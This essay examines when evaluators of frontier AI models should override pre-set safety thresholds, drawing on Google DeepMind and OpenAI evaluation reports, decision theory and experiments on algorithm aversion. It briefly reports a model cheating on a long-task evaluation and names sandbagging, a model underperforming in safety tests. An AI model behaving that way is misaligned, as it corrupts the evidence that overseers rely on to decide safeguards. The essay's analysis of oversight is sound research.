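# Discretionary overrides of standardised safety evaluation thresholds

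## What it means to override a safety threshold

In a standardised safety evaluation, assessors run the same tests on every case and compare the results with a threshold set beforehand. Banks assess borrowers this way, and prison services assess offenders. In the last few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to assess new models this way before releasing them. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents anyone from moving it after seeing the results. But a test covers only what its designers thought to include, and sooner or later the person in charge knows something about a case that the test left out. Whether the rules should let that person override the result depends on what happens when people do so, and on arrangements such as who has to sign and whether anybody checks afterwards.

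### A model above one line and below another

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a clear example. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Gemini 3 Pro was its new flagship language model in November 2025. The laboratory tested whether the model could give serious help to someone mounting a cyberattack. It set 12 hard security challenges, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in at least ten attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models. This score was above what the laboratory calls an alert threshold.

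Google DeepMind nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached the level of ability it was worried about. The model completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, each simulating an attack from beginning to end. The laboratory describes those results as preliminary and kept its cyber safeguards running as a precaution.

An **indicative threshold** is a test score fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for safety testing. For one test, on finding errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI gave the questions to 12 scientists with doctorates and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, scored 48.0%. On a similar test with a threshold of 54%, it scored 43.5%. The model was above one threshold and below another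 in the same field, so somebody had to decide what the two results meant together.

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability, described in words, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists such thresholds among the elements common to twelve developers' policies. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks when it can provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. No test measures that directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied one of its coding models, gives part of the reason. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, follow scripted attack paths, whereas a real attacker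 has to improvise in a messy network, often against defenders who are watching. OpenAI therefore treats excellent scores on its cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient to establish that a model has reached its "High" cyber level.

The **determination** is the formal decision that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. At Google DeepMind, cybersecurity experts make it after reviewing the results. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes it by judging all the available evidence as a whole. Google DeepMind can also give a middle answer, that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the dangerous level, and then applies safeguards accordingly. In August 2026, OpenAI used the same words about Critical cyber capability, the more severe of its two levels, citing test results and expert assessments.

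The safeguards come last, such as monitoring users or training a model to refuse certain requests. They usually follow from the determination, but a company can conclude that a model has not reached the threshold and keep safeguards anyway, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro. Keeping them reduces the damage if that conclusion is wrong.

### Overrides and the reasons for them

An **override** is a decision that departs from what the standardised result and its threshold prescribe. A **downward override** treats the case as less dangerous than the result indicates, and an **upward override** treats it as more dangerous.

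It seems fair to call Google DeepMind's decision a weak downward override, because it set aside a warning without breaking a rule. The laboratory might well object to the word "override". It defines an alert threshold as a sign that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. Crossing one requires only a closer look, which the laboratory took, so on a strict reading nobody overrode anything. But an alert creates a presumption that the model may soon reach the capability threshold, and somebody has to rebut it with evidence that the original test did not supply. The experts who do this can be wrong, or too keen on a convenient answer, just as they could be if the alert were binding.

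An override has also become the usual outcome. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the cyber alert threshold before Gemini 3 Pro did, and that neither met the capability threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record, the same was true of the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The **override rate**, the share of standardised results that decision-makers override, is 100% for these four alerts. The rate alone doesn't show whether the alert is triggered early, as a warning should be, or whether clearing it has become a habit.

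The same report on Gemini 3 Pro contains a mild upward case. Google DeepMind followed the test result in determining that the model had not reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but kept safeguards in place that the result did not require.

**Local evidence** is information about a particular case that the standardised evaluation does not use. For Gemini 3 Pro, this was the 13 end-to-end challenges. If Google DeepMind runs them on every model and sets a threshold for them, they will become part of the standardised evaluation and stop being local evidence. Evaluators can also use judgement when scoring, before they compare the result with the threshold. In two of the 11 challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro had found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have succeeded the intended way, and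 counted both. Without those two, the score would have been 9 out of 12.

Rules differ in whether they specify the reasons that justify an override. A rule with **stated grounds** lists them before the case arises, such as "clear an alert only if the model fails every end-to-end simulation". A rule with **unspecified grounds** lets the decision-maker clear the alert whenever the evidence as a whole seems to justify it. Stated grounds are easier to check afterwards, but whoever writes the list has to foresee cases that the designers of the test did not.

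### Decisions that look like overrides

An override makes an exception to a safety threshold for one case but leaves the threshold unchanged, whereas a revision changes it for every later model. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its capability thresholds, and in April 2026 it added a new type of level in some domains. The justification for revisions like these has to concern the threshold itself, regardless of what any single model did.

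Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer has overridden a threshold or revised it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro, the later model, did not reach it under a revised framework, which Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet the later model did better on a set of questions about laboratory biology, and its score on a virology test showed no statistically significant change. The revision probably explains at least part of why Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. The revised threshold may well be better, but a developer that revises a threshold after a model crosses it can get the practical effect of an override without having to defend one, so anyone who counts overrides should also keep a list of revisions.

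Repeating or replacing a faulty test is not an override either. When OpenAI reviewed its tests of whether models can speed up AI research, it found that one contained problems no model could solve under the test conditions, so it replaced that test. METR declined to treat its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on long software tasks as robust because it had detected an unusually high rate of cheating by the model. Both objections concern the measurement, and the threshold still applies to the result of a sound test. However, people may look for faults only in results they dislike. Throwing out a test is an override if the same defect would have gone unmentioned after a welcome score.

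Some risk areas have no formal threshold to override. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing developers' safety tests, records that the AI company Anthropic assesses cyber risk on an ongoing basis but sets no formal threshold for it at any level of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the same gap in the case of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored close to 100% on one cyber benchmark. OpenAI groups areas without thresholds as Research Categories, which include sandbagging, where a model performs worse in safety tests than it would in real use. Decisions in such areas may be good, but they are entirely discretionary, so an override rate for them would be meaningless.

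### Bias and noise

People who override a result can go wrong in two ways. Suppose five assessors each rate the danger of two models from 0 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more requires strong safeguards. Suppose the correct ratings, which nobody would know in practice, are 5 for model A and 8 for model B.

| | Model A (correct: 5) | Model B (correct: 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Assessor 2 | 3 | 8 |
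| Assessor 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Assessor 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Assessor 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 7 |

The average is one point too low for both models. This is **bias**, error that leans consistently in one direction or against one group, such as harsher ratings for models from foreign companies. The spread within each column is **noise**, unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Assessor 5 isn't simply strict or lenient, because they rate one model too high and the other too low. Both ratings fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so if assessor 5 is on duty, the harmless model gets the safeguards and the dangerous one doesn't.

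Statisticians often measure total error as the average of the assessors' squared errors. For each model here that gives 3, of which 1 comes from bias (one point, squared) and 2 from noise (the variance of the ratings). Averaging the five ratings puts both models on the correct side of the threshold, because individual errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Adding a point to every rating removes the bias but not the spread. It would correct assessor 5's rating of model B, but it would also push assessor 4's rating of model A over the threshold.

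**Calibration of assessors** means bringing assessors to the same standard through training, shared examples or a statistical correction such as that extra point. **Moderation** means having other assessors check their judgements against a common standard. Noise is the easier of the two errors to detect, because an organisation can give the same case to several people and compare their answers without knowing the right one.

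Comparing a score with a fixed threshold adds no noise of this kind, because the same score always gets the same result. The result can still be biased if the threshold is too high or too low. An override may correct that bias while adding noise.

### False alarms, misses and AUC

A **false alarm** occurs when an evaluation flags a harmless case, and a **miss** occurs when it passes a dangerous one. Suppose three dangerous models score 9, 7 and 4 on a test, and four harmless models score 8, 5, 3 and 2. If the test flags scores of 6 or higher, the harmless model that scored 8 is a false alarm and the dangerous model that scored 4 is a miss. Lowering the threshold to 4 removes the miss but adds a second false alarm, the harmless model that scored 5.

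**AUC** ("area under the curve") measures how well a score separates dangerous models from harmless ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the dangerous model scores higher in nine of the 12 possible pairs of one dangerous and one harmless model, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Moving the threshold changes the balance of misses and false alarms but does not change the AUC.

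A downward override would correct a false alarm for the model that scored 8, but it would create a miss for the model that scored 7 or the one that scored 9. The value of an override therefore depends on whether the local evidence can distinguish these models when the score has not.

### Evidence from courts, schools and banks

Much of the best evidence on overrides comes from outside AI, because other institutions make them in large numbers and often learn the outcomes. Probation officers raise and lower offender risk scores, and some of the offenders are later convicted again. Loan officers approve applicants whom a credit score would reject, and the bank learns who repaid. Teachers in England assess pupils' writing under a rule that permits exceptions, and researchers can compare teachers' assessments with test results. AI developers have no record on this scale. OpenAI made its first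 determinations under the second version of its framework in April 2025, for the models o3 and o4-mini. Even a release every month would produce only 36 determinations a year across the framework's three categories of risk. The outcomes are also hard to interpret, because if a company releases a model with safeguards and no disaster follows, the model may have been incapable of causing one, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause one.

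The comparison has some serious limits. Statisticians commonly build credit and reoffending scores from what past borrowers and offenders went on to do, but indicative thresholds for AI models have no comparable record behind them. For one test of protein design, OpenAI set the threshold at 30% based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. Even if probation officers do worse than a score with a long record, security experts may not do worse than a threshold like this. The AI tests also keep changing, which leaves little chance to learn how a given score relates to anything else. OpenAI revised its cyber tests in four system cards between April and November 2025.

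The stakes and incentives also differ. A bank can absorb some bad loans and adjust its policy as it learns. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody should plan to learn from repeated failures on that scale. An AI developer also assesses its own product, often with a launch pending, while a judge has no comparable stake in a defendant's release.

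Even courts and banks don't observe every outcome. When a bank rejects an applicant, it can't find out whether that person would have defaulted, so an unnecessary upward override can go unnoticed permanently. Records from these fields are therefore a better guide to how often, in which direction and how consistently people use discretion than to how accurate an AI developer's experts will be when they use it.

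## Theory: when an override should improve a decision

We can calculate how accurate an AI developer's experts would have to be for overriding a test to improve decisions, even though nobody can measure how accurate they are when they do it. The answer depends on how good the test is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. He sided with the formulas, but he also gave a famous example of a justified exception. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table and put the chance that he will go close to zero.

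Without such extra knowledge, an expert is very unlikely to beat the table. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose the cases are sorted into groups with identical recorded data, and let q be the share of a group in which the event happened. A forecaster who has only those data must make the same prediction, p, for every case in the group. If the penalty is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. For Glotz, q is 0.9, so predicting 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for predicting 1 and 0.25 for predicting 0.5. Other penalties can have a different best prediction, but it still depends only on q.

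Recht calls the comparison between experts and mechanical methods rigged, because judging predictions by their average performance more or less guarantees that averages will win. Experimental results are mostly consistent with the proof. In one meta-analysis he cites, experts did substantially better than mechanical methods in fewer than 6% of studies.

The proof does not apply to the broken leg because the leg is new data. It splits Glotz's Fridays into an ordinary group, where q is about 0.9, and a broken-leg group, where q is about zero. The case for an override is stronger because the fact is rare, so a table compiled from ordinary Fridays could not have included it. The fact is also decisive, and anyone can verify it by looking at the plaster cast.

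Most claimed exceptions are much weaker. Suppose a colleague notices that Glotz looks tired on 50 Fridays out of 1,000, and that he stays at home on 20% of those, twice his usual rate. The pattern is real, but if she predicts that he will stay at home whenever he looks tired, she will be right on 10 Fridays and wrong on the 40 that the table would have got right. Tiredness is also partly a matter of opinion, so a colleague who expects him to stay at home may see it more often.

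Meehl advised checking how often an expert who claims that a case is an exception was right when he made such claims before, and ignoring him if he did worse than the actuarial table. This is good advice when the expert claims that Glotz is too tired to go to the cinema, but nobody has a record of Glotz's broken legs. People accept a broken leg as an exception because they know it would keep him from going. A well-understood cause can therefore substitute for a track record, but few claimed exceptions have a cause this clear.

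### How accurate an override has to be

Suppose a company tests 100 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags eight of the dangerous models and nine of the 90 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |

Let C be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If C is 10, releasing one dangerous model without strong safeguards is as bad as putting those safeguards on ten harmless models. With no overrides, the two misses and nine false alarms are together as bad as 2 × 10 + 9 = 29 false alarms.

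Now let a reviewer clear flagged models. She clears a share h of the nine harmless ones and a share m of the eight dangerous ones, which removes 9h false alarms and adds 8m misses. She reduces the total cost only if 9h is greater than 8m × C, or

h / m > C × 8/9.

At C = 10 the right-hand side is about 8.9, so she has to clear harmless models at nearly nine times the rate at which she clears dangerous ones. A reviewer who clears six harmless models and one dangerous one is right six times out of seven, but her ratio is only 5.3 (67% to 12.5%), and she raises the total cost from 29 to 33. Even if she cleared all nine harmless models, clearing one dangerous model as well would leave the company slightly worse off than following the test.

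An upward override has to pass a different test. Let the reviewer add safeguards to a share u of the two dangerous models that were not flagged and a share v of the 81 harmless ones. She helps if 2u × C is greater than 81v, or

u / v > 81 / (2 × C).

At C = 10 this is about 4. If she catches one of the two dangerous models, she can put safeguards on nine harmless ones by mistake and her overrides will still do more good than harm.

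The same ratios apply to a single piece of evidence about a single model. Safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + C), which is about 9% at C = 10. A flagged model starts with an 8/17 (47%) chance of being dangerous. Lowering that below 9% takes evidence at least 8.9 times as common among harmless flagged models as among dangerous flagged ones. An unflagged model starts at 2/83 (2.4%), and weaker evidence is enough to raise it above 9%.

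The required ratios change a lot with C and with the quality of the test. In the table below, the weak test catches six of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags 27 harmless ones. The strong test catches nine and wrongly flags three.

| Required ratio | C = 2 | C = 10 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, downward override | 0.4 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Weak test, upward override | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
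| Example test, downward override | 1.8 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Example test, upward override | 20 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Strong test, downward override | 6 | 30 | 150 |
| Strong test, upward override | 44 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

A higher C makes downward overrides harder to justify and upward ones easier. For the example test, both ratios are 6 when C = 6.75. The product of the two ratios for a given test does not depend on C, and is 3.5 for the weak test, 36 for the example and 261 for the strong one. Disagreement about C is therefore only about how strict the requirement for one kind of override should be relative to the other, whereas a better test makes the requirements stricter overall.

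If the ratio is below 1, even a reviewer who chose at random would improve decisions. The threshold is then wrong for that value of C, and the company should revise it instead of making exceptions one at a time. The example test makes sense only if C is between about 1.1 and 40.5. For a harm that kills thousands of people, C could easily be above that range, and a test that misses two in ten dangerous models would not be good enough to justify releasing any model without safeguards.

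The share of dangerous models matters just as much. If only one model in 100 were dangerous and the test had the same error rates, the required ratio at C = 10 would fall from 8.9 to 0.8 for downward overrides and rise from 4 to about 45 for upward ones. Nobody knows the share for the most capable AI models, so two careful people can agree on the test result, the local evidence and the value of C, and still disagree about whether to override.

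### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratios above compare harmless and dangerous models that have the same test result. Evidence that separates the two well in general may separate them much less well within that group, because the test result already reflects it.

In a group of 1,000 models with the same proportions as before, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A reviewer regards clumsiness at long tasks as a sign that a model is harmless. Among the flagged models, 18 of the 90 harmless ones are clumsy (20%) and four of the 80 dangerous ones are (5%), so the ratio that matters is 4, well below the required 8.9. The ratio across all 1,000 models is 12, because 540 of the harmless models are clumsy (60%) and only five of the dangerous ones are (5%). But clumsy models also tend to score badly on the test, so most of them were never flagged. If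 the reviewer clears all 22 clumsy models that were flagged, she removes 18 false alarms but adds four misses, which count as much as 40 false alarms.

The reviewer is double counting. She lowers the test's estimate because of clumsiness, which had already lowered the score. The mistake is easy to make because two pieces of evidence that agree seem more convincing than one, even when both come from the same source.

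Google DeepMind's decision on Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the difference between new evidence and evidence already included in the score. The end-to-end simulations were new evidence, at least in part, because the original challenges did not require a complete attack. If the laboratory had argued that the model was harmless because it failed one of the original challenges, that failure would have been counted twice, since the score already included it. The simulations presumably also overlap partly with the challenges, because both depend on general hacking skill. Measuring how much the simulations add would require comparing models with similar scores on the original challenges.

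Background facts can also be counted twice. The required ratio of 8.9 already accounts for the fact that most flagged models in the example (nine of 17) turn out to be harmless, so using that fact as further evidence would count it again.

### How much freedom to give the reviewer

The argument so far assumes that the reviewer wants the same thing as the people who wrote the rule. Economists study cases where aims differ as problems of delegation. A principal, who sets the rules, decides how much freedom to give an agent, who knows more about the case but has somewhat different aims. Bengt Holmström did some of the early work in 1977 and 1984. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, consider a principal who cannot pay the agent according to the results and can only limit the agent's choices. If their aims are close enough, the principal does best by letting the agent choose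 anything between fixed limits.

A small example shows where such limits come from. Suppose the right level of safeguards for a model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only the developer can find it out. The developer always wants two points less than the right level, while the regulator wants to minimise the average squared error. That error is 8.3 if the regulator fixes the level at 5 for every model, and 4 if the developer chooses freely. The regulator does best by setting a minimum of 2 and letting the developer choose any level from there up, which lowers the error to 2.9. The developer then chooses the minimum whenever the right level is between 0 and 4, and the average right level in those cases is also 2.

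If the developer wanted a level five points lower than the regulator did, the best minimum would be 5. The developer would never choose more than that, so it would have no discretion. A smaller conflict can have the same effect if the developer knows too little. If its private information could only move the best estimate between 4 and 6, a two-point conflict would be enough for the regulator to fix the level at 5. So the regulator should allow more discretion when the developer knows more, and less when their interests diverge further. The best minimum also depends on how the regulator weighs errors. If it counts squared shortfalls ten times as heavily as squared excesses, the best minimum in the original example rises from 2 to about 6.3.

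*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) studies a decision much closer to an override. A firm knows job applicants' test scores, and a manager interviews them and forms an impression that nobody else can verify. The manager cares about quality but also favours some applicants for other reasons. The firm does best to set the share of applicants she may accept at each test score and let her choose which ones. It sets those shares so that the weakest applicant she accepts is about equally good at every score. The stronger her bias, or the less she learns from interviews, the more steeply the share should rise with the score. In the simplest version of the model, the firm can get the same outcome by requiring a minimum average test score among the people she hires. She can then hire a low scorer who impressed her if she also hires enough high scorers to meet the average.

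Often the principal doesn't know how biased the agent is. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looks for the arrangement that does best against the worst kind of agent, and finds that it can be as simple as a quota, a ranking or a budget. A reviewer who must clear exactly three of the 17 flagged models can't act on a general wish to clear more, so she may as well pick the three she thinks safest. But a quota wouldn't stop her from favouring one company's models, and it could force her to clear a model she thinks is dangerous.

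These arrangements need many cases to average over, so a company that flags three models a year can hardly ration its exceptions. They also exist because nobody else can check the agent's private impression. When the local evidence can be inspected, as a broken leg can, the principal can demand to see it.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have a parallel debate about rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A fixed threshold for a safety test is a rule, and permission to override it on unspecified grounds attaches a standard to it. Specifying the grounds in advance makes the rule more complex but doesn't turn it into a standard. Kaplow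 separates complexity from timing, and people who object to "rigid rules" are sometimes objecting only to simple ones.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, so rules save time overall when the same kind of decision comes up often. Suppose it takes 60 working days to write good grounds for overriding a cyber threshold, and that having them saves four days of argument per case. The company would recover the time after 15 cases. If it released a model every month and each release raised one case, that would take 15 months, and it may well have changed the test by then. Considering working time alone, AI developers have a fair case for deciding each override as it comes up.

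Another advantage of rules is that people can prepare for them. A developer that knows a certain score will require strong safeguards can build them before the test. If the consequence depends on a committee's judgment of all the evidence, the developer may prefer to wait and argue. The calculation in the last paragraph also assumes that whoever applies the standard does so honestly, which is doubtful when a developer is judging its own product.

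### When the test is the problem

The strongest argument for discretion is that the test may be bad. Recht points out that statistical rules go out of date as the population changes, and that medical risk assessments can stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. AI benchmarks can be faulty from the start. The derivation partly supports this argument. With the weak test in the table, a reviewer at C = 10 needs a ratio of only 2.2 to clear a flagged model, compared with 8.9 for the example test.

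Meehl's argument also applies to fewer tests than people might assume. Recht separates mechanical rules, which are any step-by-step procedures, from actuarial rules, which use the rates of past outcomes. The proof that experts can't beat a table of those rates covers only actuarial rules. Indicative thresholds for AI models are mechanical but not actuarial, because they aren't based on a record of outcomes, so nobody can defend them by citing 70 years of research on formulas.

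However, a reviewer who shows that a test is worthless only cancels the flag, which returns the model to the 10% chance of danger it had before testing. At C = 10 safeguards are worthwhile above 9%, so the model should still keep them, though only by a narrow margin. A company that wants to clear a model because the test was unsound therefore also needs some positive evidence that the model is harmless. If the fault affects every model, discretion is useful mainly as a stopgap until someone revises the test.

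Cases that the test was not built for are harder to judge. The designers of a test for chatbots may not have imagined a system that runs hundreds of copies of itself for a week. An expert can notice something about such a system that the scores don't measure, and Meehl himself thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. But Recht observes that if the new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. No one can estimate the reviewer's ratio for a new kind of system, so her confidence that it is harmless should count for little when a miss would do serious harm.

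Recht also objects to this way of reasoning because, once someone has chosen how to score decisions, the best decision follows mechanically and everything the score leaves out is overlooked. The derivation above is open to the same objection. It adds up misses as if ten small ones were equivalent to one enormous one, and it ignores who is harmed. Strict rules can also weaken the expertise that a good override depends on, because people who always defer to a procedure get out of practice. These are reasons to choose C carefully and to keep experts involved in looking for what the test missed, but they don't make an unreliable reviewer more reliable.

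### Pressure, and overrides in one direction only

The main argument for a strict rule is that people under pressure make worse exceptions. Even a little pressure can do a lot of damage. Suppose a good reviewer clears 60% of harmless flagged models and 5% of dangerous ones. Her ratio is 12, and at C = 10 she saves the company the equivalent of 1.4 false alarms per 100 models on average. If an approaching launch leads her to also clear one in ten of the flagged models she would otherwise have held back, whether or not they are dangerous, her rates rise to 64% and 14.5% and her ratio falls to 4.4. Her overrides then lose the company the equivalent of 5.8 false alarms per 100 models on average.

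The same pressure does less harm to upward overrides. Suppose the reviewer adds safeguards to half of the dangerous models that the test missed and to 5% of the harmless ones it passed. The benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 6 false alarms. If pressure makes her drop half of these overrides at random, the benefit falls to about 3, and if she stops overriding altogether, the result is the same as under the strict rule. Pressure could do more harm if it falls hardest on the most capable models, which are worth the most to the company and may also be the most likely to be dangerous. Even if she overrode only harmless models, the loss would be equivalent to about 4 false alarms.

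This is the case for a one-way right, under which reviewers may add safeguards that the test does not require but may not remove those that it does. The regulator's minimum in the delegation example works in the same way. Upward overrides can also save more than downward ones when misses do more harm. At C = 10, perfect upward overrides would save 20 and perfect downward ones only 9. Upward evidence is also often easier to verify. If a tester gets a working cyberattack out of a model that passed the test, other people can run the attack themselves, so the evidence is about as good as a broken leg. A failed attempt shows much less, since a more skilful tester might succeed.

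The argument depends on the direction of the pressure. An official whom the public blames for disasters but never for delays will tend to add safeguards too readily. If the reviewer above gave in to that pressure on one in ten of the remaining unflagged models, her upward overrides would produce a small loss instead of a gain of about 6. A one-way right should therefore allow only overrides that go against the holder's interests. For a company that assesses its own product before a launch, those are upward overrides. An upward-only right also requires a fairly high C, because at C = 2 an upward override in the example test is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 20.

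A one-way right has a drawback even in the right conditions, because it offers no way to correct false alarms. People who are stuck with them will look for ways around the rule, such as revising the threshold after an awkward result or setting it so high at the start that hardly any model crosses it. A few narrow stated grounds for downward overrides might relieve this pressure, provided they are both checkable and close to decisive. "Clear the model if it fails every end-to-end simulation" is easy to check but may not be decisive enough. If 60% of harmless flagged models fail every simulation, the ground is useful at C = 10 only if fewer than 7% of dangerous flagged models do so too, and no developer has enough known cases of either kind to tell whether that is true.

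## Experiments comparing rules with case-by-case judgement

AI developers don't have enough cases with known outcomes to measure how well their reviewers use discretion. Psychologists and economists can avoid this problem by giving people cases such as past students whose exam results the researchers already know. Most of these experiments concern grades, diagnoses or sales, but they show what people do with a rule when they are free to depart from it.

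### Experts against formulas

The best-known evidence for formulas is a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues. It covered 136 studies, the oldest from 1928, that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with those of a formula. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the formulas did 10% better on average. In a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that "not more than 5 percent" of the studies favoured the expert.

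The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and they didn't necessarily do better in the other 95% of studies, which include any where the two methods did equally well.

In medical diagnosis, prediction rules have hardly any advantage over doctors' judgement. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared the two. In 36 of 46 comparisons (78%), doctors and rules missed about the same share of diagnoses. The rules missed fewer in only two comparisons, and in both they also gave more false alarms. Doctors and rules probably differ mainly in where they set the threshold for a diagnosis.

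How well a formula predicts also depends on how it was built. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* summarises a review of seven risk assessment tools by D'Andrade and colleagues (2008). In that review, tools based on statistics about past cases predicted better than tools based on experts' agreement about what to look for. Indicative thresholds for AI models mostly resemble the tools based on experts' agreement.

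A more basic limitation of Grove's meta-analysis as evidence about overrides is that most of its studies compare an expert who decides every case with a formula that decides every case. Suppose a formula gets 80 cases out of 100 right and an expert working alone gets 70. She could still improve on the formula by following it except in four cases where she knows something important. If she is right in three of those, and the formula would have been right in one, together they get 82. Conversely, an expert who does as well as the formula overall may have no idea which of its answers to change.

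### After people see a formula fail

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, to find out why people reject formulas that predict better than they do. Some participants predicted how well MBA students had done, and others ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

In the first study, participants were split at random into four groups. Three groups began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the model's errors, their own errors or both. The fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten cases.

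The model did better in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and nearly twice as large on the airline task. Even so, people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect was statistically significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. Seeing the human's larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

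Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report the opposite preference, for algorithms over human judgement. The two findings may be compatible, because in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human.

Safety reviewers are likely to see a test's least accurate results. In the earlier example of 100 AI models, the test classified 89 correctly, but nine of the 17 models it flagged were harmless. A reviewer who looks only at flagged models will find the test wrong more often than right. She never sees the 81 harmless models it passed, so she may trust it less than she should.

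These experiments do not closely resemble a real override. Participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts at once, which is closer to scrapping a threshold than to making an exception to it. They also had no information beyond the model's inputs.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Later experiments let people use a model but change some of its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They told participants that they could use a statistical model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between the unaltered model and their own forecasts. Two other groups had the same choice, but could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. One of these groups could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles,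 and the other could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose a forecasting model if they could adjust it, and they made more accurate forecasts as a result. In a second study, the size of the adjustment they could make had little effect on their choice. In a third, people did better in the long run when the experimenters limited the size of their adjustments.

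The adjustments themselves may not have helped, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite five earlier papers as evidence that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. The benefit can come entirely from more people using the model. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles, and their adjustments raise the model's error from 17.5 to 18.5. The average error is about 22.8 if 30% of people accept a fixed model and the rest use their own forecasts, but about 20.5 if 70% accept an adjustable one.

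An organisation that could make everybody use the fixed model would do even better, with an error of 17.5. These results therefore support discretion mainly where people can refuse the rule or find a way around it. AI developers that write their own thresholds can do either, which is a reason to give them a little room for exceptions. The results suggest that a little may be enough. Nobody can adjust a yes-or-no determination by 10 percentiles, but a company could let reviewers remove some safeguards from a flagged model and not others.

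### Information the algorithm lacks

In the experiments closest to a justified override, people know something that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They suspected that participants would average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving their own the same weight every time, whether or not they had useful private information.

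Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A shop manager has a vague feeling that the first will sell 120. She expects the second to sell 200, because she knows a school has just placed a large order. If she goes halfway in both cases, she will predict 110 and 150, when she should keep the first prediction at 100 and raise the second to 200. Going halfway would also lead someone who knew about Professor Glotz's broken leg to put his chance of going to the cinema at 45%.

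Participants did tend to behave this way, and it increased their prediction error by 20–61%. They adjusted the algorithm's predictions when they had nothing to add, and adjusted them too little when they knew something important. Telling them to trust the algorithm more would have made the second problem worse.

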